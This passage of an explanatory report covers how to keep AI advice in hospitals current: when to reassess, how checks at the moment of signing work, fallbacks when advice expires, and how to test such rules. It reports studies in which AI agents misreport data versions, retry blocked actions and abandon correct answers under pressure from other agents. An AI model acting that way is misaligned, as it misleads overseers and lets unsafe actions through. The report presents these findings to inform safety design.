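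This evidence favors fresh assessments, with two reservations. Qwen3-8B was barely better than guessing with either method (AUROC about 0.54), and a model that can do the task may handle its earlier answers better. The fresh assessment also had all the measurements since the patient entered intensive care, so the previous estimate added no facts. On a ward, earlier advice may reflect a conversation that nobody wrote down. The system should then include the missing fact in the new assessment, such as the patient's refusal of injections, but not the old conclusion.

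Fresh assessments also use more tokens. In the ward with 200 live recommendations, the facts for each recommendation change ten times a day. Rereading 150,000 tokens of records after every change would use 300 million tokens a day, whereas updating from 5,000 tokens of old advice and new facts would use 10 million. Software can narrow the gap by using the stored basis to ignore changes to facts that the advice doesn't use.

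#### Answers that flip without new facts

A language model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose that it reverses its advice on an unchanged case in only 2% of runs. Over 24 hourly runs, the chance of at least one reversal is

1 − 0.98²⁴ ≈ 38%.

A doctor who received each reversal would soon stop trusting the system. Zeng and Zhang found little such instability when they added irrelevant or repeated facts. Repeated facts changed the estimate in 3% of cases, and irrelevant ones never did.

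Pressure from others is more of a problem. In one of the TRACE tests, four AI agents argued for a wrong answer while the question stayed the same, and a Qwen model abandoned its correct answer in 29.9% of cases. TRACE reduced this to 6.6%. Restoring the model's original memory reduced it further, to 3.7%, but that method would also bring back an answer that had expired.

A reasonable design is to have the model reassess the case without seeing its earlier advice, then have ordinary software compare the two answers. If they differ, the software checks whether any of the facts recorded as the basis for the earlier advice have changed. If it finds a changed fact, the message to the doctor can name it. If it finds none, it runs the assessment a few more times, and if the difference persists, a pharmacist or doctor decides. The software shouldn't discard the new answer just because no facts have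 changed, since the old advice may have been wrong from the start.

### Old entries that still matter

A new assessment depends on which parts of the patient's record the model reads. Imperial College London's *Relevance Over Recall* argues that AI should give less weight to old, inaccurate or superseded entries and more to recent, relevant and reaffirmed ones, as clinicians do. Otherwise a doubtful diagnosis from years ago can keep reappearing in summaries, including AI-written ones, and influence how staff see the patient. Irrelevant past events also give clinicians more to read.

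Superseded entries are easy to handle. For other entries, age alone is a poor guide to whether they still apply. If a system halved an entry's weight every year, the penicillin allergy from 2009 would have less than a hundred-thousandth of its original weight by 2026, even though the patient could still have a fatal reaction.

Reaffirmation does not solve this. A patient with a known penicillin allergy doesn't get penicillin, so as long as the warning works, no new reaction confirms it. A pacemaker, a removed spleen or a past reaction to an anesthetic may also go unmentioned for years and then determine whether a treatment is safe.

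Old allergy entries can also be wrong. Someone may have recorded an upset stomach as an allergy, or the patient may have outgrown a real allergy, and the entry then keeps the patient off the best antibiotic. That is a reason to have the allergy tested, since you can't tell whether an entry is true from its age.

The weight of an entry should therefore depend on what could make it untrue. A temperature reading loses its value within hours, and a home address can change at any time. An allergy should stay in every assessment that involves a related drug until a clinician removes it and records the reason. The record for the woman with the leg wound lists no penicillin allergy, based on her answer on Monday. If an older entry described a severe reaction, that answer should not silently overwrite it. Cephalexin is chemically related to penicillin, so someone should resolve the contradiction before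 she takes the first dose.

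## Checking again at the moment of action

Even a fresh assessment can go out of date before anyone acts on it. Suppose the dosing program confirms 5 mg for the apixaban patient at 07:30. His doctor opens the order at 07:40, takes a phone call and signs at 07:55. If a creatinine result of 1.6 arrived at 07:45, she has signed for the wrong dose. The last chance to catch this is a check as she signs or, when an AI agent acts by itself, as it acts.

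Databases have had protections against this problem for decades, but a designer still has to choose which changes should block the action. An any-change check blocks it if anything in the system has changed since the agent read the facts. A version check blocks it only if the record the agent used has changed. The database detects this by giving each record a version number that goes up with every change. A condition check blocks the action only if something it requires is no longer true.

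### A test with harmless and harmful changes

In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) compared the three checks on sixteen operations that AI agents might carry out on computer systems, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file or giving someone access. For each operation, they listed the conditions that make it safe, including that nobody has already done it.

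Suppose an agent plans to release a data snapshot for general use, which is safe only if the snapshot has passed validation. The agent reads version 17 of the snapshot's record. A failed validation or a routine audit entry would raise the version to 18, but only the failed validation would make the release unsafe. A note in a separate log would leave the version at 17. The any-change check would block the release after any of these events, the version check after the failed validation or the audit entry, and the condition check only after the failed validation.

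The researchers ran the operations on a PostgreSQL database while a second program changed something just before the agent's action took effect. They tested each check on 3,520 attempts, including 1,600 with a harmless change and 1,600 with a harmful one.

| Check | Harmless changes blocked | Unsafe actions, share of all attempts | Attempts that ended safely with the job done |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45.5% | 54.5% |
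| Any-change | 100% | 0% | 29.0% |
| Version | 80% | 0% | 38.1% |
| Condition | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

The blocking rates largely follow from the design. An any-change check blocks every harmless change by definition. The version check blocked 80% of them because that share affected the record it monitored, and its rate would differ in a system with a different mix of changes.

A second test measured needless blocking in a busy system. Sixteen programs made changes at random times while agents paused for 0.3 seconds between reading and acting. The version check needlessly blocked 4.8% of attempts when 10% of the changes were harmless, and 45.5% when 70% were harmless. With 70% harmless changes, agents safely completed 77.8% of attempts using the condition check, 33.5% using the version check and only 3.5% using the any-change check. A hospital patient's chart also changes all day, mostly in ways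 that don't affect any given order.

The check and the action also have to happen in a single step. When the software checked first and acted separately, a change between the two made the check no better than having none. This rarely happened when changes came at random times, and at most 0.2% of attempts were unsafe. But the apixaban patient's doctor left the order open for 15 minutes. A check that ran when the doctor opened the order would have missed the new creatinine result, so the software should run the check when the doctor signs.

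### What the condition check misses

Zheng and colleagues also tested five hazards that their written conditions did not cover. In one, the approval for giving someone access had expired. In another, a different job had started using the file the agent was about to delete. The condition check let all five through every time.

The other two checks caught three of the five, because those three changed the record being acted on. All the checks missed the newly used file and a used-up quota, because the database stored this information in other tables. Even the any-change check detects only the changes its counter includes.

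Adding a missing condition may not be enough. The researchers required that no other job be using the file. This worked if the other job had already registered its use, but the agent still deleted the file in all 100 trials in which the job registered during the deletion. They fixed this by making both programs wait for the same lock, which added about 0.2 milliseconds.

The check must also test conditions against current data. When it read permissions from a saved copy, it allowed actions for which permission had just been withdrawn.

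### Why the software should record the version

A version check requires the version number of the data the agent read. The agent can report this number itself, or the software can record it when it supplies the data. Zheng and colleagues compared the two methods on 3,456 actions proposed by three small language models. The check let through unsafe actions in 4.9% of decisions when it relied on the number the model reported, and in none when it used the software's record.

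The errors arose when a model was shown version 17 but wrote 18. If a harmful change then raised the record to version 18, the numbers matched and the action went ahead. Phi-4-mini gave a wrong number in 43.7% of its proposals, and 14.7% of its decisions were unsafe. Models that copied the number reliably had rates of 1.1% or less. Larger models probably make this mistake less often, but the software already has the number, so there is no reason to depend on a model for it.

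The models' own confidence did not help either, since it was about as good as chance at separating safe actions from unsafe ones. This is unsurprising because the models had no information about the change.

The software also has to record everything the agent read. *Global Coherence* (2026) proves that if it does, and if each check and the action that follows it happen as a single step, the result is the same as if the agents had taken turns. With a language model, the hard part is keeping a full record, because something it read several steps earlier can still influence what it does. If an agent reads a note about bleeding gums and drafts an apixaban order twenty minutes later, the record for that order has to include the note.

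The message an agent receives after a block also affects whether it retries. Zheng and colleagues varied this message in 1,839 cases where a harmful change had led to a block. When the models learned only that the version had changed and received a possibly outdated copy of the data, they tried the same action again in 48.2% of cases. Providing current data reduced this to 26.6%, and adding that a condition had failed reduced it to 5.2%. When the message named the condition and its current value, the rate was 1.6%. The check would stop these retries too, but they waste time. A message such as "Creatinine is now 1.6; the limit for this dose is 1.5" is therefore better than "The chart has changed."

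### The three checks on a drug order

Zheng and colleagues' work did not cover medicine, so applying their checks to a prescription is only an analogy. The table shows what each check would do if something happened after the AI advised giving apixaban 5 mg but before the doctor signed the prescription.

| Event | Any-change check | Version check | Condition check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse records what the patient ate | Block | Allow | Allow |
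| Creatinine rises from 1.2 to 1.3 | Block | Block | Allow |
| Creatinine rises from 1.2 to 1.6 | Block | Block | Block |
| Another doctor orders apixaban | Block | Block | Block |
| A test shows severe liver disease, which the program does not consider | Block | Allow | Allow |
| The patient takes ibuprofen that his wife brought from home | Allow | Allow | Allow |

A hospital could combine the checks. A failed condition would block the order, and the list of triggers already supplies most of the conditions. If a fact in the basis had changed but every condition still held, the software would rerun the dosing program and block the order only if the answer changed. It would log other changes so a pharmacist could later find conditions missing from the list, such as liver disease. Nobody has tested this combination on prescriptions.

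The software should run the same check whenever a nurse scans one of the patient's tablets.

### What should happen until someone decides

Blocking an operation can also be harmful. Leaving an unused file in place for another hour does almost no harm, but two of the sixteen operations were replacing a stolen credential and disabling a former employee's account, and blocking those leaves an intruder with access. In medicine, Walker, Budgell and colleagues (2019) note in *Antibiotic Review Kit for Hospitals (ARK-Hospital)* that when an infection is life-threatening, even an hour's delay in giving an effective antibiotic raises the risk of death.

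Every check and time limit therefore needs a fallback, as in the freshness contract Shraga and colleagues proposed. For a treatment already running, the software can let it continue, stop it, return to standard care or ask a person.

Returning to standard care when advice expires works well if the advice made small adjustments to an established routine. For example, when a program's advice on a patient's insulin dose expires, nurses can go back to the hospital's usual dosing chart. Returning to standard care would be dangerous if the program had departed from it for a good reason, such as the patient's allergy to the standard drug.

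Asking a person is usually the best way to reach the right decision, but the person may not answer in time, so it can't be the only fallback. Early antibiotic review policies in Britain call for doctors to reconsider antibiotics after 48 to 72 hours. *Early antibiotic review and AWaRe prescribing in respiratory infections* followed 640 patients at two hospitals and found that only 51.3% had their first review on day 2 or 3, while 19.4% waited until day 7. Until the review, treatment must either continue or stop, and hospitals have long experience of both with antibiotics.

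#### Treatment that runs on

Many hospitals use automatic stop orders, which end a prescription after a set number of days unless a doctor renews it. Engels, Evans and McKenna (2004), in *Effect on Duration of Antimicrobial Therapy*, studied a 452-bed teaching hospital that abolished its seven-day stop order. The share of antibiotic courses lasting more than eight days rose from 11.8% to 17.2%. The researchers did not read the patients' records, so some of the longer courses may have been necessary.

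The hospital then introduced a five-day stop, but the share fell only to 15.6%. Engels and colleagues suspect that doctors could not yet decide at five days and ordered longer courses to avoid the reminders. A shortage of pharmacists may also have contributed. When a time limit ends before the relevant facts are available, people may renew a treatment without reassessing it. Public Health Ontario's *Automatic Stop Orders* warns that doctors who don't know the patient may do the same, and adds that switching from a drip to tablets can restart the time limit.

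Continuing antibiotics unnecessarily can harm patients and breeds resistant bacteria. Walker and colleagues put the rate of adverse reactions to antibiotics at about 20%. Yet doctors stopped fewer than 10% of British hospital antibiotic prescriptions at review in 2017, although studies suggested that they could safely have stopped 20% to 30%.

The Antibiotic Review Kit is meant to change this by reversing the default. Doctors first write a short prescription for a possible or probable infection. At the review within 72 hours, they start from "Stop unless I can justify continuing", according to NIHR's *Antibiotic review kit changed prescribing behaviour*. *A complex ePrescribing-based Anti-Microbial Stewardship (ePAMS+) intervention for hospitals* reports that with the kit, the share of prescriptions reviewed within 72 hours rose from 91% to 99%, and the share stopped rose from 9% to 35%.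 Most prescriptions were already being reviewed, so the new default and the training probably mattered more than the extra reviews.

The effect on total use was smaller. In *Antibiotic review kit for hospitals (ARK-Hospital)*, Llewelyn, Budgell and colleagues followed 39 British hospital organizations and found that antibiotic use per admission fell by 4.8% a year (95% confidence interval 0.2% to 9.1%). They had hoped for a 15% reduction. Deaths within 30 days fell slightly at first and then rose by 3.0% a year, which could be due to chance. NIHR reports that the rise appeared only after the pandemic began.

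A reminder can also shorten treatment without stopping it automatically. At a Tokyo hospital, pharmacists posted a note in the patient's record when a course of one antibiotic passed 7 days, and a second note when it passed 14. Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) report in *Effect of a 7-Day and 14-Day Antibiotic Time-Out Reminder Alert (TORA)* that the share of courses lasting at least 14 days fell from 15.0% to 10.3%, while 30-day mortality hardly changed (7.7% before and 7.8% after). The work took about 15 minutes per weekday. The study had no comparison group, and the share of courses lasting at least 7 days also fell, although the first note came too late to affect it directly.

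#### Treatment that lapses unnoticed

Stopping treatment by default can also harm patients. Engels and colleagues cite a report from another hospital, where automatic stops interrupted needed antibiotics six times in one year. The patients missed two to seven days of treatment. Four stayed in hospital longer, and the missed doses may have contributed to one death. In five of the six cases, nobody had attached the warning notice to the doctor's orders.

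Such gaps may be common. Koppel (2005), in *Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems*, describes a hospital where doctors had to get certain antibiotics approved again after three days. The reminder was a sticker on the paper chart, while the orders were in the computer. In a survey of 261 doctors in training, 83% had seen at least one unintended gap in antibiotic treatment in the past three months. At the same hospital, 51% reported delays of several hours in canceling a drug, so patients risked both missing drugs they needed and receiving drugs for too long.

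A second look can catch many lapses. At three Philadelphia hospitals where antibiotic orders stopped automatically after seven days, pharmacists reviewed every order that had just expired. Over 13 months they contacted doctors about 401 apparent mistakes, and doctors restarted the drug in 295 cases, according to *Assessing an intervention to improve the safety of automatic stop orders* (Dutcher, Yeager and colleagues, 2020). Doctors restarted treatment in 52 of the 59 cases involving the most dangerous infections, such as sepsis. Each contact took 5 to 10 minutes. Some doctors would have noticed the lapse anyway, so the pharmacists may have prevented fewer than 295 gaps in treatment.

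A children's hospital did better still with two layers of review. Its doctors had to give every antibiotic order an end date, and pharmacists received a list of the drugs about to stop. *Effectiveness and safety of mandatory antimicrobial indications and durations* (Wirtz, Burns and Lee, 2020) reports that the infection team had to prompt a new order in 7.3% of cases, but only three orders (0.07%) led to missed doses, and no child came to harm. Without the prompts, far more doses could have been missed.

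### A rule for choosing the fallback

The best fallback depends on how harmful each error would be and how likely it is. Let w be the chance that the patient still needs the treatment, S the harm per day of stopping it if he does, and R the harm per day of continuing it if he doesn't. Treatment should continue by default if

w × S > (1 − w) × R.

The table applies this rule with invented values.

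| Treatment overdue for review | w | S | R | Expected harm of stopping | Expected harm of continuing | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic for a confirmed blood infection | 0.9 | 50 | 1 | 45 | 0.1 | Continue |
| Apixaban for atrial fibrillation | 0.95 | 10 | 3 | 9.5 | 0.15 | Continue |
| Antibiotic started as a precaution, with negative cultures and a patient who is well | 0.1 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Stop |
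| Sleeping pill started in hospital a few days ago | 0.2 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 4 | Stop |

If standard care is an option, the hospital should also estimate its expected harm and choose the least harmful of the three options. For antibiotics, R should include the harm that resistant bacteria do to other patients, which a doctor treating one patient can easily overlook.

Hospital data can help estimate w. At a Toronto children's hospital with a 72-hour stop, about 90% of the meropenem courses that continued past 72 hours were appropriate (Dash, Huynh and colleagues, 2026, *Long-term Impact of Automatic Stop Orders on Prolonged Broad Spectrum Antimicrobial therapy*). With w = 0.9, stopping by default makes sense only if an unneeded day of treatment does more than nine times as much harm as a missed one. Newborns who get antibiotics at birth are different because few turn out to be infected. *Stop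 in Time* describes an automatic stop for them that gave doctors no warning, with no increase in adverse events.

Software can also use a safety check to find patients for whom w is low. *Effects of an Opt-Out Protocol for Antibiotic De-escalation among Selected Patients* (Moehring, Yarrington and colleagues, 2021) describes a randomized trial at ten US hospitals that screened 9,606 patients with suspected sepsis and negative blood cultures, and enrolled 767 (8%) after a 23-item check. For patients in the intervention group, a pharmacist or doctor contacted the treating team and presented stopping or narrowing the antibiotics as the default. Even so, 79% of these patients stayed on antibiotics, compared with 84% under usual care. Deaths and relapses did not differ, though a trial of this size could have missed a small difference.

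Even the best fallback leaves the smaller of the two expected harms, which a prompt answer from a person could remove. In the table, this remaining harm is largest for the precautionary antibiotic, at 0.5 per day. The choice of fallback is also least certain for that patient, because the antibiotic should continue if S is 10 instead of 5. A pharmacist with time for only one of these four reviews should therefore start there, even though the blood infection is far more dangerous.

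## Testing whether the rules work

A hospital has to guess many of the numbers behind its time limits, triggers and fallbacks, such as how much harm a missed dose would do. Once the rules are running, it can check how well they work. It needs several measures, because a rule can do well on one by doing badly on another.

### Five measures

Suppose a hospital's software gives 1,000 recommendations about drug doses. Later events, such as new creatinine results, make 200 of them stale, and the other 800 stay valid for as long as anyone needs them. The table uses invented figures to compare a 24-hour time limit with a 6-hour one.

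| Measure | How to calculate it | 24-hour limit | 6-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions on stale advice | Actions taken on stale advice ÷ all actions taken on advice | 90 ÷ 900 = 10% | 20 ÷ 670 = 3% |
| Stale hours on screen | Hours that stale advice stayed visible ÷ recommendations that went stale | 1,800 ÷ 200 = 9 hours | 500 ÷ 200 = 2.5 hours |
| Valid advice withdrawn | Recommendations withdrawn or lapsed while still valid ÷ recommendations that stayed valid | 40 ÷ 800 = 5% | 200 ÷ 800 = 25% |
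| Missed events | Events that made advice stale but set off no trigger ÷ all events that made advice stale | 30 ÷ 200 = 15% | 30 ÷ 200 = 15% |
| Notices per changed action | Notices sent ÷ actions that people changed because of them | 300 ÷ 100 = 3 | 900 ÷ 120 = 7.5 |

The shorter limit prevents 70 actions on stale advice but removes another 160 recommendations that were still valid. It is therefore worthwhile only if acting on a stale recommendation does at least 160 ÷ 70 ≈ 2.3 times as much harm as losing a valid one. This ratio does not account for the 600 extra notices.

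The hospital should report the counts as well as the percentages. A rule that withdrew all advice after one minute would bring actions on stale advice close to zero, but only because hardly anyone would have advice to act on.

The share of missed events is the same under both limits because a time limit doesn't help a trigger detect anything. It only shortens the time a miss goes uncorrected. To find the misses, the hospital has to look for them separately, for example by having pharmacists read a random sample of charts. If it counted only the events its triggers detected, it would never find a miss. The veterans' hospital in Houston had this problem with its misdirected cancer test alerts.

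Averages can also hide differences between groups of patients. In the log of the BEACON warning system in Bern, Noori and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.87 for men and 0.81 for women in predicting circulatory failure. A hospital should therefore calculate each measure separately for its main patient groups.

### Replaying old cases

The easiest test uses past records. The hospital takes each old recommendation, reconstructs the patient's record as it stood 6, 12, 24 and 48 hours later, and checks whether the program or a reviewer would still give the same advice. The share of recommendations that would differ at each interval shows how fast that kind of advice goes out of date. The hospital can then apply a proposed time limit or trigger to the same cases and count how many outdated recommendations it would have caught.

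The reconstructed record must contain only what the software could have read at the time. Research databases make this difficult. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) studied a University of Michigan model that predicts which patients will catch *C. difficile*, a bowel infection that spreads in hospitals. Data took between a day and a week to reach the research database, and staff sometimes backdated vital signs. If a nurse measured a low blood pressure at 13:00 but entered it at 16:00, a replay could show the software reacting to the reading three hours before it was available.

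Ötles and colleagues compared the model's results on stored data from 2019–2020 with its live predictions for 26,864 hospital stays over the following year. The AUROC fell only from 0.778 to 0.767, which could be due to chance. The Brier score, which measures the error in predicted probabilities, rose more clearly, from 0.163 to 0.189. Ötles and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to differences in how the software obtained the data, not to changes in patients or care. Such differences probably matter more when testing time limits, because the result depends on exactly when each fact became available.

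Hindsight can also mislead human reviewers. A reviewer who has seen that a patient developed sepsis on Thursday will find signs of it in Tuesday's chart. Yang and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the record in order and locking each verdict before revealing the next part, or having different reviewers judge different points in the same patient's stay. They also recommend including patients who had no complications.

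#### When a model gives the verdicts

A language model can review far more cases than a person, but it sometimes changes its answer without any new facts. The hospital can measure how often by running each case twice on identical records. Let u be the share of verdicts that change between identical runs, and c the share that change in the replay. If the model never misses a real change, the true stale share s satisfies

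c = s + (1 − s)u, so s = (c − u) ÷ (1 − u).

With c = 12% and u = 2%, about 10.2% of the advice is really stale.

Over time, a developer may update the reviewing model, which could make a stable advice program appear to improve or get worse. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends regularly having the model rescore a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already judged. If those scores change, the reviewing model has changed. Because the fixed cases can't show whether the model still works on current patients, clinicians should also review new cases.

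#### What the old record cannot reveal

People acted on some of the old advice, which changed the record that the replay uses. Advice may look stale only because a doctor has already treated the problem, as with the potassium alerts at Zuyderland.

A successful warning can look like a false alarm. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, points out that treatment after a high-risk prediction can prevent the event that would have shown the prediction was right.

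Using only cases where nobody followed the advice doesn't solve this, because doctors usually have reasons for ignoring it. Those patients may have been healthier, or close to death and receiving only comfort care. A replay also can't include results of tests that nobody ordered. For example, if a new rule would have prompted a creatinine test at midnight, the old record won't contain that result.

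Replay is still a good way to discard bad rules. If a proposed trigger would have missed half of the important culture results last year, the hospital doesn't need to try it on patients.

### Why a live test needs a comparison group

The next step is to run the new rule on live data without showing its output to staff. This reveals late or missing data without affecting anyone's care, but it can't show how people would respond.

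Once staff see the notices, the hospital has to find out which staff actions the notices caused. In the third Boston email trial, doctors acted on about 61% of actionable late results with the emails and 56% without them. Without that comparison, the hospital might have credited the emails with every action. The measure "notices per changed action" also counts orders that doctors would have changed anyway.

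*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) proposes comparing clinicians alone, the model alone, and clinicians with the model's alerts. For a sepsis warning, the comparison would show whether the alerts found patients who were not already on antibiotics. A replay can estimate how well the model performs alone, but only a live test can show what clinicians do with its alerts.

Randomizing whole wards is usually better than randomizing patients. A doctor who gets a notice about one patient's kidneys may start checking the kidneys of her other patients too, including those in the comparison group. The drawback is that a ward trial needs more data. Detecting a fall in stale actions from 10% to 3% takes about 190 actions per group if the actions are independent, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of detecting the difference. Actions on the same ward tend to be alike. With 50 actions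 per ward and a modest correlation of 0.05 between them, the number needed rises by a factor of

1 + (50 − 1) × 0.05 = 3.45,

to about 660 actions, or 14 wards per group.

A hospital that can't randomize may be able to use regression discontinuity, which compares patients just above an alert threshold with patients just below it. If risk scores above 60 trigger an alert, patients scoring 59 and 61 should be nearly alike except for the alert. The method normally assumes that one patient's treatment does not affect another patient's outcome. That assumption may fail if the hospital keeps retraining the model, because the treatment of earlier patients then influences which later patients get an alert. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) uses simulations to work out how to evaluate models that are retrained this way. It also reports that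 only a small fraction of publications on clinical risk models measure their effect on patients.

### High scores for late warnings

A model can do well on tests by predicting what clinicians have already noticed. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested an early version of Epic's sepsis model on 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. The model calculated a score every 20 minutes. The researchers used each patient's highest score up to a cutoff time, then moved the cutoff earlier.

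| Predictions included | AUROC | Sepsis patients flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before clinicians had begun to act | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Kamran and colleagues treated the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as the sign that clinicians had begun to act. In 84.8% of the stays with sepsis, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria. Using only predictions made before that first order, the model flagged about one in five patients with sepsis and, judging by the other figures, about one in five without it. An alert at that stage therefore did almost nothing to distinguish patients with sepsis from those without it.

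The early test was somewhat biased against the model. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of admission, which left little time for them to get a high score. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, and those whose doctors never ordered any of these tests or treatments could reach their highest score at any time in their stay. This may explain why the AUROC fell slightly below 0.5. The whole-stay score had the opposite bias, since patients with sepsis stayed about three times as long as the others.

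A simpler model that did not use clinicians' orders also did worse on the earlier data, falling from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's larger drop therefore probably comes partly from having less data and partly from its reliance on what clinicians were doing.

Epic's updated model does much better. Yang and colleagues found that its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across hospitals, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when the evaluation stopped at the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order. But a high AUROC doesn't guarantee useful alerts. Wong and colleagues tested the updated model at four US health systems and found that staff still received many alerts, few of which were correct, and that results varied widely between institutions.

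Even the formal onset of sepsis may be too late a reference point. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey of 153 clinicians who read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the standard definition. Most evaluations would count a warning three hours before that point as early, but these clinicians would have started treatment about four hours before the warning.

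The same error affects monitors for language models. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors meant to predict when a model will start repeating itself endlessly. A rule that reacted only when the response reached its maximum length had an almost perfect AUROC, because every endless repetition reaches the maximum, but it could never give a warning in time to stop one. The paper recommends marking where each failure begins, counting alarms before and after that point separately, and setting the alarm threshold in advance.

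#### Alerts that never switch off

Another scoring error is to give alerts credit for staying on. Suppose an alert for low blood pressure switches on at the start of a four-hour operation and never switches off, and the patient's pressure falls three times. If the evaluation credits the alert with every fall that happens while it is on, the alert scores three out of three with no false alarms, even though the anesthetist could not have used it to tell when the pressure would fall.

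*Forecasting cumulative intraoperative hypotension burden* (Zhao, 2026) avoids this by letting each new alert count for at most one episode, which must begin 1 to 15 minutes later. The alert must switch off and on again before it can count for another. In the example, the permanent alert would count for at most one fall, and for none if the pressure stayed normal for the first 15 minutes.

Zhao applied this scoring to 523 operations in Seoul. The best models' forecasts of how far and how long pressure would fall had about 24% less error than forecasts based on the current pressure alone. These better forecasts did not lead to reliable warnings. With a limit on false alerts, one of these models warned of only 96 of 589 episodes (16.3%), and only 14% of its alerts came before an episode they could be matched to.

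The definition of a false alert also matters. In the same study, a simple rule based on the current pressure produced only 0.03 false alerts per hour, but it produced 0.46 alerts per hour in total and caught 1.9% of the episodes. Most of the other alerts came when the pressure was already low, and Zhao counts these separately from false alerts. An evaluation should therefore report all alerts per hour as well as false ones.

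Hospital warnings can also outlast their cause. Noori and colleagues followed 15 tetanus patients at a hospital in Ho Chi Minh City and found that an AI system's alerts increased as patients got worse but stayed frequent while they recovered. Measuring "stale hours on screen" would detect this problem, which a test that counted only the deteriorations the system caught would miss.

### What the logs must contain

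Hospitals can calculate these measures only if their software records the right events. Noori and colleagues propose a standard log, MedLog, that adds a record each time an AI model runs. Each record has nine parts: a header with times and identifiers, the model's version, the user, the patient or other subject, the inputs, the model's intermediate work, its output, the outcome and any feedback. The software writes the first part before the model answers, so failed runs are also recorded, and it can add the outcome weeks later.

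The header includes when the software fetched the inputs. The log also needs the time of each measurement, because a recommendation's age counts from when the measurements were taken.

Some of the most important entries record what happened to the advice after the model ran.

| Measure | Entries the log needs |
|---|---|
| Actions on stale advice | Each order or dose, with the version of the advice the person had seen |
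| Stale hours on screen | When each version appeared and disappeared, and when the fact that made it stale became available |
| Valid advice withdrawn | Each withdrawal or expiry, with its reason and the result of a later check |
| Missed events | New facts and the triggers they set off, including facts that set off none |
| Notices per changed action | Notices sent, opened and held back, with any change to the order afterwards |

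*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* similarly recommends logging every suggestion with the action and outcome that followed, so that others can recalculate how useful the system was.

Such logs grow quickly. The Bern intensive care unit produced 223,840 records for 212 patients in 114 days, or more than 1,000 per patient. Noori and colleagues suggest keeping full details after a major update and only a sample at other times. The sample should include quiet periods as well as alerts, because no trigger fires when an event is missed.

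To protect privacy, MedLog can store links to patient data instead of copies. This saves space but can undermine an audit. If the laboratory later corrects a creatinine from 1.2 to 1.6, the link may lead to the corrected value and make the original advice look like a mistake. The link should point to the exact version the model read.

### What the US regulator asks for

In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), revised in January, explains how the agency applies the law's four conditions. The software must not analyze medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's decision instead of replacing it. The professional must also be able to review the basis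 for the advice independently.

The FDA says software for urgent decisions fails the last condition, because a clinician is unlikely to have time for such a review. It also cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, which it expects to be stronger under time pressure. A program that detects sepsis and raises an alarm is therefore a medical device. A program that predicts a patient's risk of a heart attack or stroke can avoid regulation, unless the prediction covers the next 24 hours.

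FDA does not define how urgent a decision has to be. The law firm Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support CDS software guidance* (2026) notes that the 2022 version also left this question open. Another law firm's article, Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), gives 24 hours as an example of an immediate response. That figure probably comes from the heart attack example, where it describes how far ahead the program predicts, not how soon a doctor must respond.

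The gap matters for advice that can change. The doctor may have all day to consider the apixaban program's first dose recommendation, but when the creatinine result arrives at 3 a.m., she has five hours to change the order. The guidance doesn't make clear whether a second message from the program, prompted by that result, would make it a medical device.

FDA pays more attention to the age of medical knowledge than to the age of patient data. It recommends that developers identify the guidelines they used, for example by date or version, and keep information such as drug labels up to date. For patient data, it asks them to state which inputs the software needs, how to obtain them and what quality they must have, and to show the user any missing or unexpected values. Test or measurement dates appear only in examples, such as a program that reminds doctors to order blood sugar tests for diabetic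 patients and one that tracks how many steps a patient with lung disease walks each day. None of the four recommendations on letting clinicians review the basis for the software's advice covers when that advice should expire.

A developer could therefore follow these recommendations and display "creatinine 1.2 mg/dL" without showing that the sample was two days old. The guidance is not binding, and developers are free to do more than it recommends. A maximum age for each input would fit among the data quality requirements. A hospital could demand these limits, along with the collection times and log entries described above, before it buys the software.
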